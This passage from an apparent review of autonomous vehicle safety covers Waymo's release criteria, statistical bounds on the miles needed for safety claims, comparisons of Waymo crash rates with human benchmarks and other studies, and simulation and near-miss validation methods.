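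Kalra and Groves examined 500 possible futures. Introducing AVs early saved more lives in the near term in most of them and in the long term in all of them. This is partly because AVs in the model improve faster when more of them are on the road. In the early scenario, they are nearly perfect by 2035, five years before the delayed cars go on sale.

The direction of the result is not very surprising, however, because if every AV is safer than the human driver it replaces, each year of delay means more deaths, unless AVs lead people to drive much more. The model mainly shows how many more deaths there could be. The hard part is knowing that the cars are safer at launch, and Koopman and Wagner are still right to object that the model assumes this knowledge. Kalra herself said that how to measure safety before wide use remained an open question.

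Kalra's own recommendation was more cautious than the headline figures. She thought a major backlash against even a relatively safe AV could halt the industry and lead to the most deaths, so the right moment to start was "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving start-up he had co-founded, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for influenced the research.

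RAND's scenarios are about cars that consumers buy. Starting early is less risky for a robotaxi company, which keeps control of its fleet and can take it off the road. Companies also no longer all seem to face the same choice between starting with slightly safer cars and waiting for nearly perfect ones. Waymo says its cars prevent 94 percent of serious crashes. If they prevent deaths about as well, they already meet RAND's standard for "nearly perfect". A newcomer with a short record still has to choose.

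### Objections to judging by total harm

Pedestrians and cyclists share the road with a new fleet whether or not they want to. Schneier's *AI vs. Human Drivers* quotes a critic who finds it odd that AV testing continues after deaths that would surely have halted a drug trial. The critic is not convinced by the reply that human drivers would have killed people anyway. Koopman and Widen write that if an early fleet is more dangerous than human drivers, today's road users bear a risk so that future road users can be safer.

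The German ethics commission said that risks technology cannot avoid can be acceptable if the overall balance is positive. Human drivers also put others at risk without asking them. These arguments support a company that has sound reasons to expect less harm during the stage it is about to open, but not one that expects to do more harm now and make up for it later.

Public trust may depend on more than the number of crashes. California barred Waymo from its freeways after cars entered a construction zone, although Waymo reported no injuries or collisions there. Koopman and Widen cite research by Liu and colleagues suggesting that people might tolerate AVs four to five times as safe as human drivers, but broad acceptance would take a hundredfold improvement. *Automated vehicles* mentions a British survey in which a standard above careful and competent driving could significantly increase public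 support. The government still proposed the lower standard because nobody had defined a measurable higher one, and because it expected a stricter rule to delay the safety benefits.

Total harm can also fall while harm to one group rises. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of an AV that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall. They want AVs to avoid such transfers of risk, especially to vulnerable people such as children, road workers and cyclists. Under Britain's draft principles, AVs should similarly avoid a disproportionate increase in risk to any group.

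Waymo's record is reassuring for the larger groups of road users. In its analysis of 56.7 million miles, which the British consultation cites, injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92 percent less frequent than with human drivers, and those involving cyclists and motorcyclists were each 82 percent less frequent. For smaller groups, such as children getting off school buses, a fleet may have too few crashes to compare. A company then has to rely on tests and on how often its cars break the rules that protect those people.

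Koopman and Widen also object that a good average can excuse negligent driving. In their example, AVs reduce pedestrian deaths by 90 percent, but every remaining death happens because an AV drove through a stop sign. An otherwise excellent record would not excuse a human driver in court for such a death. They would hold the computer to the same standard and make the manufacturer responsible.

They also do not want companies to excuse crashes on the grounds that another driver was legally at fault. If robotaxis brake unpredictably and other drivers hit them from behind twice as often as usual, the extra crashes count against the robotaxis even if the other drivers are legally at fault every time. A company should therefore do better than human drivers both on the crashes it causes and on all crashes together.

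Koopman would set a reasonable threshold for each concern rather than demand perfection. This is his answer to the objection that blocking a fleet that halves road deaths, because of how the remaining deaths occur, leaves more people dead. The thresholds would cover total harm, defensive driving, transfers of risk, traffic rules, negligence and several other matters. A company that meets them all need not wait for further improvement, but cannot make up for missing one by doing especially well on another.

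The decision therefore depends on the thresholds, and Koopman leaves their exact levels open. The conflict between meeting them and saving lives is less serious when the fleet is small. If 50 cars sometimes drive through stop signs, the company can usually fix the software before adding more cars, and the delay leads to few extra deaths because so few cars are involved. The conflict is more serious for a large fleet that already prevents many deaths and has a fault that would take months to fix.

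### Waymo's release criteria

The twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published in 2025 show how Waymo combines numerical comparisons with other requirements. Favarò and colleagues describe the criteria for system safety, verification and validation, risk management, and field safety as process-based, meaning that Waymo checks whether the work is rigorous and complete. The other labels in the table follow from the criteria's descriptions.

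| Criterion | What Waymo reviews | Type |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Analysis of hazards from faults, design limits and foreseeable misuse, and checks on the remedies | Process |
| Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do | Risk judgment |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks, and the risk from any that has not | Process |
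| Collision avoidance testing | Scores against a model driver in conflicts that others start | Statistical |
| Predicted collision risk | Predicted crashes per million miles, by severity, against a human benchmark | Statistical |
| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars against targets | Statistical |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of compliance, plus a review of selected events | Mostly statistical |
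| Vulnerable road users | Notable events near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Qualitative, using some rates |
| High severity | Coverage of the scenarios most likely to injure people, performance in them, and how often new ones turn up | Mixed |
| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible harm from each known bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it | Risk judgment and process |
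| Risk management | Whether staff have reviewed and approved every remaining risk above "very low" and met deadlines | Process |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet in service, with the option to suspend it | Process |

Only predicted collision risk directly compares the AV's crashes per mile with human drivers'. It is still a forecast, because Waymo combines real collisions and near collisions with simulations of how they might have turned out. The reviewers consider how confident they are in the difference between the AV and the human benchmark, which resembles bounding the crash rate at a stated confidence level. They also consider how large the fleet will be, as they would if they were limiting the expected number of harms.

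Collision avoidance scores are statistical in a weaker sense, because engineers choose the scenarios. They cannot work out a crash rate from a good score in a group of scenarios unless they also know how often each kind of conflict happens on the road. Some process criteria also involve numbers, such as the percentage of safety analyses completed, but these do not measure how the car drives.

According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo judges the remaining risk qualitatively from the twelve results instead of adding them into one score, and no criterion formally takes priority. A single event has blocked a deployment in the past, but they say that one failing indicator seldom makes the risk unreasonable. Waymo could therefore approve a release that misses one of its targets. Koopman's approach would forbid that release if the missed target were a minimum standard.

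Approval also comes with conditions. Waymo can exclude dense fog from the operational design domain, introduce new software gradually, cap the fleet's total mileage, and assign fewer of those miles to a city where it is less sure of the risks. The mileage cap limits harm in the same way the 50-car stage does.

The specialists responsible for each method report to a committee of senior leaders, which makes a recommendation to Waymo's Safety Board. The board approves the targets before each evaluation and later decides on the release. Setting targets in advance makes it harder to relax them to suit a disappointing result. However, the same board makes both decisions. The paper also omits the targets, so outsiders cannot tell whether cars with a 10 percent chance of being three times as dangerous as human drivers would pass. Favarò and colleagues want industry and regulators to agree on minimum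 benchmarks eventually, but only after a more precise discussion of which measurements to combine.

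## How many miles a safety claim needs, and what has been driven

A company can justify a small first stage with a forecast of its cars' crash rate. To make a stronger safety claim, it eventually has to compare its cars' actual crashes with those of human drivers. The number of miles needed for this comparison depends on the type of crash and on how much safer the cars are than human drivers.

### The classical bound

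The usual calculation again assumes that mishaps happen independently and at a constant rate, so at b mishaps per mile the chance of driving n miles without one is e^(−bn). To show that its rate is at most b, a company picks a distance that a more dangerous fleet would be unlikely to cover without a mishap. For a confidence level C, it sets e^(−bn) equal to 1 − C, which gives

n = −ln(1 − C) / b

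At 95 percent confidence, −ln(1 − C) is almost exactly 3, so the company has to drive about three times the average distance between mishaps at the rate b. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles and got the 275 million miles that Bishop and colleagues cite. At 50 percent confidence, which the automotive industry sometimes uses for vehicle components, the distance falls to 64 million miles. At 99 percent it rises to 422 million.

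The 95 percent confidence level means that cars exactly as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, which also depends on one's prior belief about their safety.

Good cars can fail it too. Cars half as deadly as human drivers have only a 22 percent chance of covering 275 million miles without a death. A company can make the test more forgiving by allowing some deaths and driving further. If it allows k deaths, it needs the distance at which cars as deadly as human drivers would have a 5 percent chance of k or fewer. Writing x for the number of deaths expected at the human rate, the condition is

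e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2 + … + xᵏ/k!) = 0.05

and the distance is x / b.

| Deaths allowed | Deaths expected at the human rate | Miles needed | Chance of passing if half as deadly | Chance of passing if a tenth as deadly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million | 39% | 97% |

The company has to choose a row before it starts the test. Suppose it plans to drive 275 million miles, extends the test to 435 million after a death, and extends it again to 578 million after a second death. Cars as deadly as human drivers would pass at one of those three points about 9 percent of the time, nearly twice the intended 5 percent.

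All of this assumes that the rate is constant. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes Strigini's observation that the argument assumes neither the system nor the way people use it changes, whereas a growing fleet gets new software and drives on new roads.

### Why a small improvement takes billions of miles

A company whose cars are only slightly safer than human drivers has a much harder task. With r for the AV death rate and h for the human one, Kalra and Paddock estimate the distance as

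n = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95 percent confidence, and the 0.842 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. If its cars are 20 percent less deadly than human drivers, the company would need to drive them 11.3 billion miles to show it.

The reason is that chance variation hides small differences. Over 275 million miles, human drivers would cause about 3.0 deaths and the safer cars 2.4, but chance could easily move the second number up or down by one or two. Over 11.3 billion miles, the expected numbers are 124 and 99, and chance typically moves the second by only about 10. The expected gap grows in proportion to the distance, while chance variation grows only with the square root of the distance.

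Because the formula squares the gap, showing that cars are only 5 percent less deadly takes about 19 times as many miles, or 215 billion. Americans together drive that far in almost four weeks. The early cars in RAND's scenario were 10 percent safer than the average driver, and showing that would take about 51 billion miles. Waymo would need about 245 years to drive that far at its present pace of about 4 million miles a week.

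Human driving would also change in the meantime. Kalra and Paddock note that the US death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. They concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars. Developers could not demonstrate a modest improvement that way after release either.

### Waymo's record on injuries

When Kalra and Paddock wrote their paper, the Google project that became Waymo had 55 cars and had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, according to Waymo's safety data page, its cars had driven 271.3 million rider-only miles in five areas. They probably passed 275 million within a week. In September, Waymo announced that over this distance its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had.

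That percentage comes from very few crashes. In the data to March 2026, which cover 220.6 million miles, Waymo had 0.01 such crashes per million miles and human drivers had 0.23. The percentages for each city imply exactly three Waymo crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix.

For three crashes, the 95 percent Poisson interval for the expected number of crashes runs from 0.62 to 8.77. If the expected number were 8.77, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or fewer crashes. If it were 0.62, there would be a 2.5 percent chance of three or more. Dividing by 220.6 million miles gives a range of 0.003 to 0.040 crashes per million miles, which is 83 to 99 percent below the human rate, if the estimate of the human rate is right.

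The data to June also imply three crashes, so Waymo apparently added none in another 50.7 million miles, over which human drivers would have had about 11. Some Waymo crashes may still be missing, because the company relies on police reports to decide which injuries were serious and marks a case "unknown" if the report doesn't arrive in time. But about 40 crashes would have to be missing before the difference stopped being statistically significant.

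A company can settle claims about milder crashes much sooner. The next table applies the 95 percent formula to the human rates in Waymo's June data and to the US death rate. It assumes that no mishaps occur and that the company with 50 cars drives each one 1,000 miles per week.

| Mishap | Human rate per million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for Waymo | Time for 50 cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
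| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.8 million | 1.4 days | 4 months |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 1.9 million | 3 days | 9 months |
| Crash with serious or fatal injury | 0.21 | 14 million | 4 weeks | 5.5 years |
| Death | 0.011 | 275 million | 16 months | 106 years |

No large fleet avoids all injury crashes. Waymo's cars have one about every 1.5 million miles, usually involving someone else's vehicle. A more realistic test would allow two injury crashes in 1.7 million miles. Cars as safe as Waymo's would pass it about 90 percent of the time. The 50 cars would need about eight months to drive that distance.

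Waymo's results in Atlanta show the same difference. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had no serious-injury crashes in 5.4 million miles there, compared with 1.2 expected from human drivers. Human drivers would have had a 30 percent chance of doing as well, so this is weak evidence that the cars are safer. But the cars also had about five injury crashes of any kind, compared with about 35 expected, and that gap is far too large to be luck.

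### How Waymo builds the human benchmark

Each of these comparisons depends on the human rate, which is harder to measure than Waymo's. Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and estimates of miles driven in the counties where the cars operate. They keep only the data for passenger vehicles on surface streets, so the results don't cover freeways.

Waymo's researchers then adjust for where the cars drive by dividing each city into small cells and weighting the human crash rate in each by Waymo's mileage there. Suppose human drivers crash twice as often per mile downtown as in the suburbs. If residents do 20 percent of their driving downtown and robotaxis do 80 percent, the citywide human rate is 1.2 times the suburban rate, but the rate for humans driving where the robotaxis do would be 1.8 times. The researchers cannot make the same adjustment for time of day because the human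 mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than other cars do, the benchmark is too low and understates Waymo's advantage.

The third adjustment is for crashes that nobody reports to the police. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear about 32 percent of injury crashes. Waymo's researchers therefore raise the injury crash rate for human drivers by almost half. Without the adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent. The researchers don't adjust the rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, although some of those probably go unreported too.

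The comparison with human drivers also depends on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. If two human drivers each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A robotaxi that hits another car after 100 miles has the same rate as each of those drivers. Waymo therefore counts crashed vehicles per mile for both its fleet and human drivers. Police-reported crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing a fleet's record with the number of human crashes per mile makes the fleet look almost twice as bad as it is.

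Robotaxi crash counts come from reports that companies must file under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Waymo includes every crash in which its car, moving or stopped, touches something, regardless of fault, and classifies each crash by the worst injury to anyone involved. It leaves out cars that were legally parked because police data do not include parked vehicles either.

Since June 2025, the federal order has no longer required companies to report crashes with less than $1,000 of damage and no injury, unless the AV was alone or struck something. Waymo (2025) explained that it stopped comparing AV and human crashes that only damage property because no human data follow this rule. Companies must still report injury and airbag crashes in full.

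### What other studies found

Waymo's researchers published the method in peer-reviewed papers before the fleet reached its current size. The largest of these studies, by Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million rider-only miles and divides crashes into eleven types. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that it found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 96 percent fewer crashes at intersections. Waymo's data to June 2026 show the same pattern. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with 404 expected from human drivers, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with 169 expected. Rear-end crashes now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes.

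The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, used a different method to check the record. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports on 977 incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They removed the robotaxi crashes that a reasonable person would not have reported to the police, rather than raising the human crash rate to allow for unreported crashes. Two of the three researchers had to agree to settle a case, and they discussed the rest.

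The analysis included 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower (95 percent interval, 60 to 75 percent). Its rate of crashes with injuries was 81 percent lower.

This reduction is close to the 82 percent that Waymo reports, even though the underlying crash rates differ by more than a factor of two. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its cars and 3.77 for human drivers, while Teoh and colleagues report 0.28 and 1.49. Teoh and colleagues counted fewer minor injuries for both groups and did not weight the human rate toward the busy streets where Waymo drives.

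They agree less well in some places. Teoh and colleagues found only 35 percent fewer police-reportable crashes in San Francisco, and 3 percent more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested that the San Francisco figure may reflect inconsistencies in what counts as reportable. Waymo's release notes support this, because they describe systematic under-reporting of minor crashes in California. The IIHS estimated that the rate of crashes involving cyclists was 19 percent higher than for human drivers, but this estimate came from three crashes and is compatible with anything from a 62 percent reduction to almost a fourfold increase.

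Insurance claims provide another check, because they come from people who say that the insured car caused them a loss. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) gives the study's counts as nine claims for property damage and two for bodily injury. These were 88 and 92 percent below the human rates, which implies that human drivers would have had about 75 and 25 claims over the same distance. Two bodily injury claims are a small sample, but even the upper end of the Poisson interval for them is about 70 percent below the human figure.

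The Swiss Re study also compared Waymo with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021, to test whether Waymo's lower claim rates were due only to its newer cars. Waymo still had 86 percent fewer property claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims, so newer cars explain only a small part of the difference.

A third approach, which needs no mileage data, is to compare the mix of crashes instead of their frequency. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) does this, so it can include every company that files federal reports. Jang used a language model to sort 828 incidents from 2021 to 2024 into the same categories as a national sample of police-reported crashes. The share of single-vehicle crashes was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. The share of crashes in which one car turns across another's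 path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large as for human drivers.

In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars rear-ended another vehicle about 0.12 times as often as they were rear-ended. For human drivers, this ratio is 1 by definition of the sample. Being hit more often also lowers the ratio, so the result would be less reassuring if robotaxis provoked rear-end crashes by braking abruptly. However, Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40 percent less often than human-driven cars, though the estimate is not quite statistically significant. The mix of crashes cannot show whether a fleet is safer overall, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

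### Fatal crashes

Waymo does not publish a separate count of fatal crashes because, it says, its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on any company's robotaxis up to December 2024. This is weak evidence about Waymo's safety, because human drivers covering its 50 million driverless miles would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes, with a one-in-three chance of having none. Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks incidents, lists one death among the reports Waymo filed in 2025 up to August 26, from a San Francisco collision that January. A robotaxi's involvement in a fatal crash does not mean that it caused the crash.

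Waymo's serious-injury category, which includes deaths, contained three crashes to June 2026. So unless police reports were missing, Waymo's cars had at most three fatal crashes on surface streets in the five areas by then. Any fatal crashes on freeways or in newer cities would be additional.

Kalra and Paddock's human rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles counts deaths. A count of Waymo cars in fatal crashes should be compared with a human rate that counts vehicles, so that a two-car crash with one death counts twice. That rate is higher, at about 2.2 per 100 million miles in the IIHS data, where human drivers were in 4,895 fatal crashes in 222 billion miles. It is not adjusted for where Waymo drives, but it covers similar roads.

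| Waymo's fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | Highest rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence, per 100 million miles | Miles needed to show a rate below 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 136 million |
| 1 | 1.7 | 215 million |
| 2 | 2.3 | 286 million |
| 3 | 2.9 | 352 million |

If Waymo's cars had been in one fatal crash by June, the company could already claim that they are in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. With two, it would have been slightly short of the miles needed, and with three it would have needed about 80 million more. It has probably driven those since, so it may now be able to make the claim if there have been no further deaths. Showing how large the reduction is will take much longer.

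### Objections to the record

The most common complaint is that the average human driver is a low standard. Teoh and colleagues agree that outperforming that driver does not make a fleet "safe". Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate in each city.

Kalra and Paddock cite estimates that alcohol plays a part in 41 percent of fatal crashes, distraction in 10 percent and fatigue in 2.5 percent. Removing all of these crashes from the human record, ignoring any overlap between them and leaving the human mileage unchanged all favor the human drivers. Even with these assumptions, if the same percentages apply to serious injuries, human drivers would have had about 27 serious crashes over Waymo's mileage to June, compared with Waymo's three, a reduction of 89 percent. The low bar is therefore not a serious problem for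 Waymo's result on these crashes, though it would be for a company whose cars were 20 percent better than average.

A better objection is that a robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one person in it. About half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes were empty. When the car was empty, 81 percent of crashes only damaged property, compared with 55 percent when someone was inside. Jang estimates that occupancy accounts for about 42 percent of the difference in how often the more serious crashes injure someone.

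Jang's figure describes what happens once a crash has occurred, so it does not erase 42 percent of Waymo's advantage. If the empty cars' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied cars' did, the IIHS count of injury crashes would have been roughly 40 percent higher. The same increase in Waymo's count would shrink its reduction from 82 to about 75 percent. Airbag crashes are a useful check because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and Waymo's reduction in those crashes is also 82 percent.

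Hawkins (2026) reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. They are clearly incomplete in one sense, because a crash count omits incidents without a collision, such as blocking an ambulance or entering a construction zone.

Waymo is less likely to be hiding injury crashes, because federal law requires companies to report them, NHTSA can investigate, and anyone can compare the list Waymo publishes with the federal files. Its mileage has no such check, because Waymo supplies the figures voluntarily and the IIHS study used the same ones. But Waymo would have to be overstating its mileage more than fivefold for its injury rate to equal that of human drivers.

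Another limit, raised by analysts and mentioned in Quartz (2026), is that the cars drive only on city roads Waymo has already mapped. Weighting by area makes the comparison fair on those roads, but it cannot be used to predict how the cars would do on other roads or in snow, which rarely falls in the cities in the data.

Robotaxis could also add traffic, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or even reverse the benefit of fewer injuries per mile. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars could drive about five and a half miles for every human-driven mile they replace before total injury crashes increased. Trips that replace a train ride or a walk remove no human driving, so they add some risk from car crashes.

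### Other companies

None of this evidence applies to other companies' cars. Federal rules require every company to report crashes but not mileage, and Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's competitors publish either no mileage or very little. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* lists 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 for Amazon's Zoox, including crashes with a safety driver aboard. Without the mileage, nobody outside the companies can tell whether those counts are high or low for the distance driven.

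Even Jang's method, which needs no mileage data, is limited by the small number of incidents outside Waymo. Only 121 of the 576 driverless incidents from 2021 to 2024 involved another company. When Jang excluded Waymo, the rear-end ratio was similar, at 0.14, but its interval ran from 0 to 0.45.

Teoh and colleagues want NHTSA to require every company to report its mileage by month and location, separating driverless from supervised driving. They also want standard crash and injury codes, because three people cannot keep reading every report as fleets grow. Until then, a new company that wants to cite its driving record has to publish its mileage voluntarily, as Waymo does.

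## Evidence gathered before driverless operation

A company that has not yet removed its safety drivers has no rider-only miles to count, so its case for the first driverless stage has to rely on "leading indicators", which suggest how safe the cars will be. These include near misses, disengagements and the quality of the engineering. Crashes and injuries in service are "lagging indicators", which show how safe the cars have been. Bishop and colleagues credit RAND with popularizing both terms and say the major concern now is how leading indicators relate to actual safety.

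### Scenario tests in simulation

In scenario testing, engineers describe a situation, such as a cyclist crossing ahead, vary the speeds, distances and weather, and count how often the software fails. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, show what it takes to turn these counts into an overall failure rate. If engineers sort all situations into n groups, the chance of failing in a random real situation is

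θ = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + wₙθₙ

where wᵢ is group i's share of real situations and θᵢ is the chance of failure within it. Suppose the software fails 1 percent of the time in one group. If that group makes up a tenth of real situations, it adds one failure per 1,000 situations. If it makes up one in 10,000, it adds one per million. Simulation can estimate the failure chances, but the shares have to come from road data, and they change when a city digs up a street.

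Engineers often stop testing once they have covered a chosen set of combinations, but Zhao and colleagues object that full coverage does not establish a crash rate. Engineers also have to choose arbitrarily how finely to divide a continuous quantity such as speed. ISO 21448, an international standard on hazards that can arise without any part breaking, has a stopping rule for road tests that uses the formula for the classical bound, but replaces the human crash rate with the highest acceptable rate of hazardous behavior. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out that this rule works only if the test routes sufficiently cover the hazardous situations, including unknown ones.

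Scenario tests are not always the quickest way to find faults. If a fault causes a failure in one of every 100,000 real situations, a company that tests 100,000 randomly drawn situations has a 63 percent chance of finding it. The company could instead spread the same number of tests equally over 100 groups of situations, only one of which the fault affects. In Zhao and colleagues' model, the company is then almost certain to find the fault if that group makes up 0.1 percent of driving, but has only a 5 percent chance if it makes up 20 percent. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 percent of faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation, so rarely that fixing many such faults would barely improve safety.

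Crashes are so rare that ordinary simulation spends nearly all its running time on uneventful driving. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) therefore multiplied the probability of predicted collisions by 3,000. Engineers correct for this by giving each resulting crash less weight, so that roughly 3,000 simulated crashes count as one. This greatly reduces the computing needed, but the estimated crash rate still depends on the original probabilities. If real drivers cut in twice as often as the simulated ones, the true rate of cut-in crashes will be about twice the estimate. The estimate also omits crashes caused by hazards that the simulator doesn't include.

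### How well simulation matches the road

*TeraSim* (2025) tested the planning software of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated everyday traffic. The planner crashed once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The planner received perfect information about its surroundings, so sensor errors cannot explain the result. The crash rate alone is not enough to tell whether the planner was very poor or the simulated traffic was far more dangerous than real traffic.

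Simulated drivers can behave unrealistically just before a collision. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) reports that drivers in real crashes brake harder as the collision approaches, while simulated drivers in scenarios from two existing crash generators mostly kept accelerating into the AV. An AV that fails such a test might have coped with a real driver.

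Simulators that learn from recorded driving can underrepresent crashes because the recordings contain very few of them. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tested a simulator that had also learned to generate collisions. It generated a collision 86 percent of the time when started from accident footage half a second before impact, and 8 percent of the time when started from routine clips in the same collection. The simulator may be good enough for steering the driving software away from a bad maneuver, but the 8 percent rate is far too high for estimating how often a car would crash.

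Simulations can reproduce overall crash rates about right. *Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) simulated human and automated vehicles with a distribution that makes extreme behavior fairly common, and the crash rates were statistically consistent with real ones. With a bell curve, which makes extremes very rare, the simulation significantly underestimated the risk. This is encouraging, but a company needs to predict the crash rate of a new vehicle, and nobody knows that vehicle's real rate yet.

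The company can at least check its simulator against its own road tests. In an invented example by Zhao and colleagues, a car has near misses in 17 of 500 situations on the road (3.4 percent) and in 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25 percent). The simulator passes if there is 95 percent confidence that the two rates differ by less than two percentage points, but the confidence is only 83 percent. Doubling the number of simulations raises it to 91 percent, still short of the target, and the simulator passes only after engineers improve it. The check is much weaker for crashes, because a sample of 500 real situations will usually contain none, so a simulator that wrongly produces none would pass.

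Simulation can also make estimates from a small number of road tests more precise. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) paired 138 real drives through intersections with simulations of the same drives, and used the differences to correct the results of 781 further simulations. The real and simulated results for the nearest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995, and the combined estimate of the average was as precise as one from 807 real drives. However, this average provides little evidence about rare collisions, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not cover such extremes.

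The benefit shrinks quickly when the correlation is lower. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues used a simulation with fixed traffic to predict the results of a more compute-intensive one in which traffic reacts. For the share of intersection scenes in which the car came within a second of a collision, the correlation was about 0.43. At that level, even unlimited fixed-traffic simulation would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 18 percent. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) similarly found that, across eight driving systems, overall scores on a less compute-intensive test had a correlation of 0.90 with performance in a full simulation, but its collision scores had a correlation of only 0.45, which could easily be chance with so few systems.

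### Closed tracks and laboratories

Closed-track tests are most useful for specific claims, such as how quickly the car stops for a pedestrian dummy. Even for such a claim, 300 runs without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, only that the car fails less than 1 percent of the time. Bloomfield and colleagues add that track tests are harder to repeat exactly than simulations, and their failures are harder to diagnose.

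Tests on real hardware can reveal problems that simulation misses. Bloomfield and colleagues tested a self-driving golf cart both in simulation and on rollers in a laboratory. In the laboratory, a single brake command forced the cart to stop completely before it could accelerate again. The cart's lidar, a laser sensor installed partly to cover the camera's blind spot, also had trouble detecting obstacles there. Neither problem had appeared in simulation. But the laboratory also caused errors that would be unlikely on a road. For example, the cart's vision software often classified a picture of a car on a white panel as a bed.

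### Replaying real encounters

When a safety driver takes over, nobody sees what the car would have done. Engineers can reconstruct the scene in simulation, let the software continue, and check whether it would have crashed. They can also put the software in the place of a driver who crashed. *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025) does this and grades each result by the shortest time to collision, which is the number of seconds left before impact if both vehicles kept moving as they were. It counts zero as a crash and anything above zero, up to half a second, as a near crash.

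The other vehicle in these replays follows a predetermined path, whatever the AV does. *AETHER* (2026) measured the effect of this by running 656 pairs of simulations, with recorded traffic in one and reactive traffic in the other. When the other vehicles could react, collisions that were not the AV's fault fell by about 28 per 100 runs. In the runs with recorded traffic, nearly all such collisions with vehicles were rear-end crashes in which the recorded vehicle drove into the AV, and the AV had braked hard beforehand in only 6 percent of them. Collisions that were the AV's fault hardly changed. Fixed replay therefore seems adequate for finding the AV's own mistakes, but it greatly exaggerates how often other vehicles would hit it.

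Simulating traffic that reacts to the vehicle requires a model of how people react, and that model may be wrong. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, caution that such a simulation may not establish what would have happened.

### From near misses to crashes

Near misses are common enough to count during supervised testing, but engineers still need to know how often they lead to crashes. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes how researchers estimate this with extreme value theory. They record the shortest time to collision in each encounter, fit a curve to the smallest values, and extend the curve to zero, where a crash occurs. Some researchers have done this with data from AV sensors in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

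*Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) compared crash rates predicted from simulated near misses with police records. The study simulated human traffic at five junctions in Leeds, England, which had between 0.33 and 2.67 crashes a year. The predictions fell within the 95 percent interval for the real crash rate at all five.

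This is promising, but the test was easy to pass. The junction with the fewest crashes had one in three years, so its interval ran from 0.01 to 1.86 crashes a year. The method was also unstable. When Liu and colleagues fitted one curve to all five simulated hours at each junction, instead of a curve for each hour, only three predictions fell within the intervals. At one junction, the prediction dropped from 1.79 crashes a year to 0.01, while the actual rate was 1.

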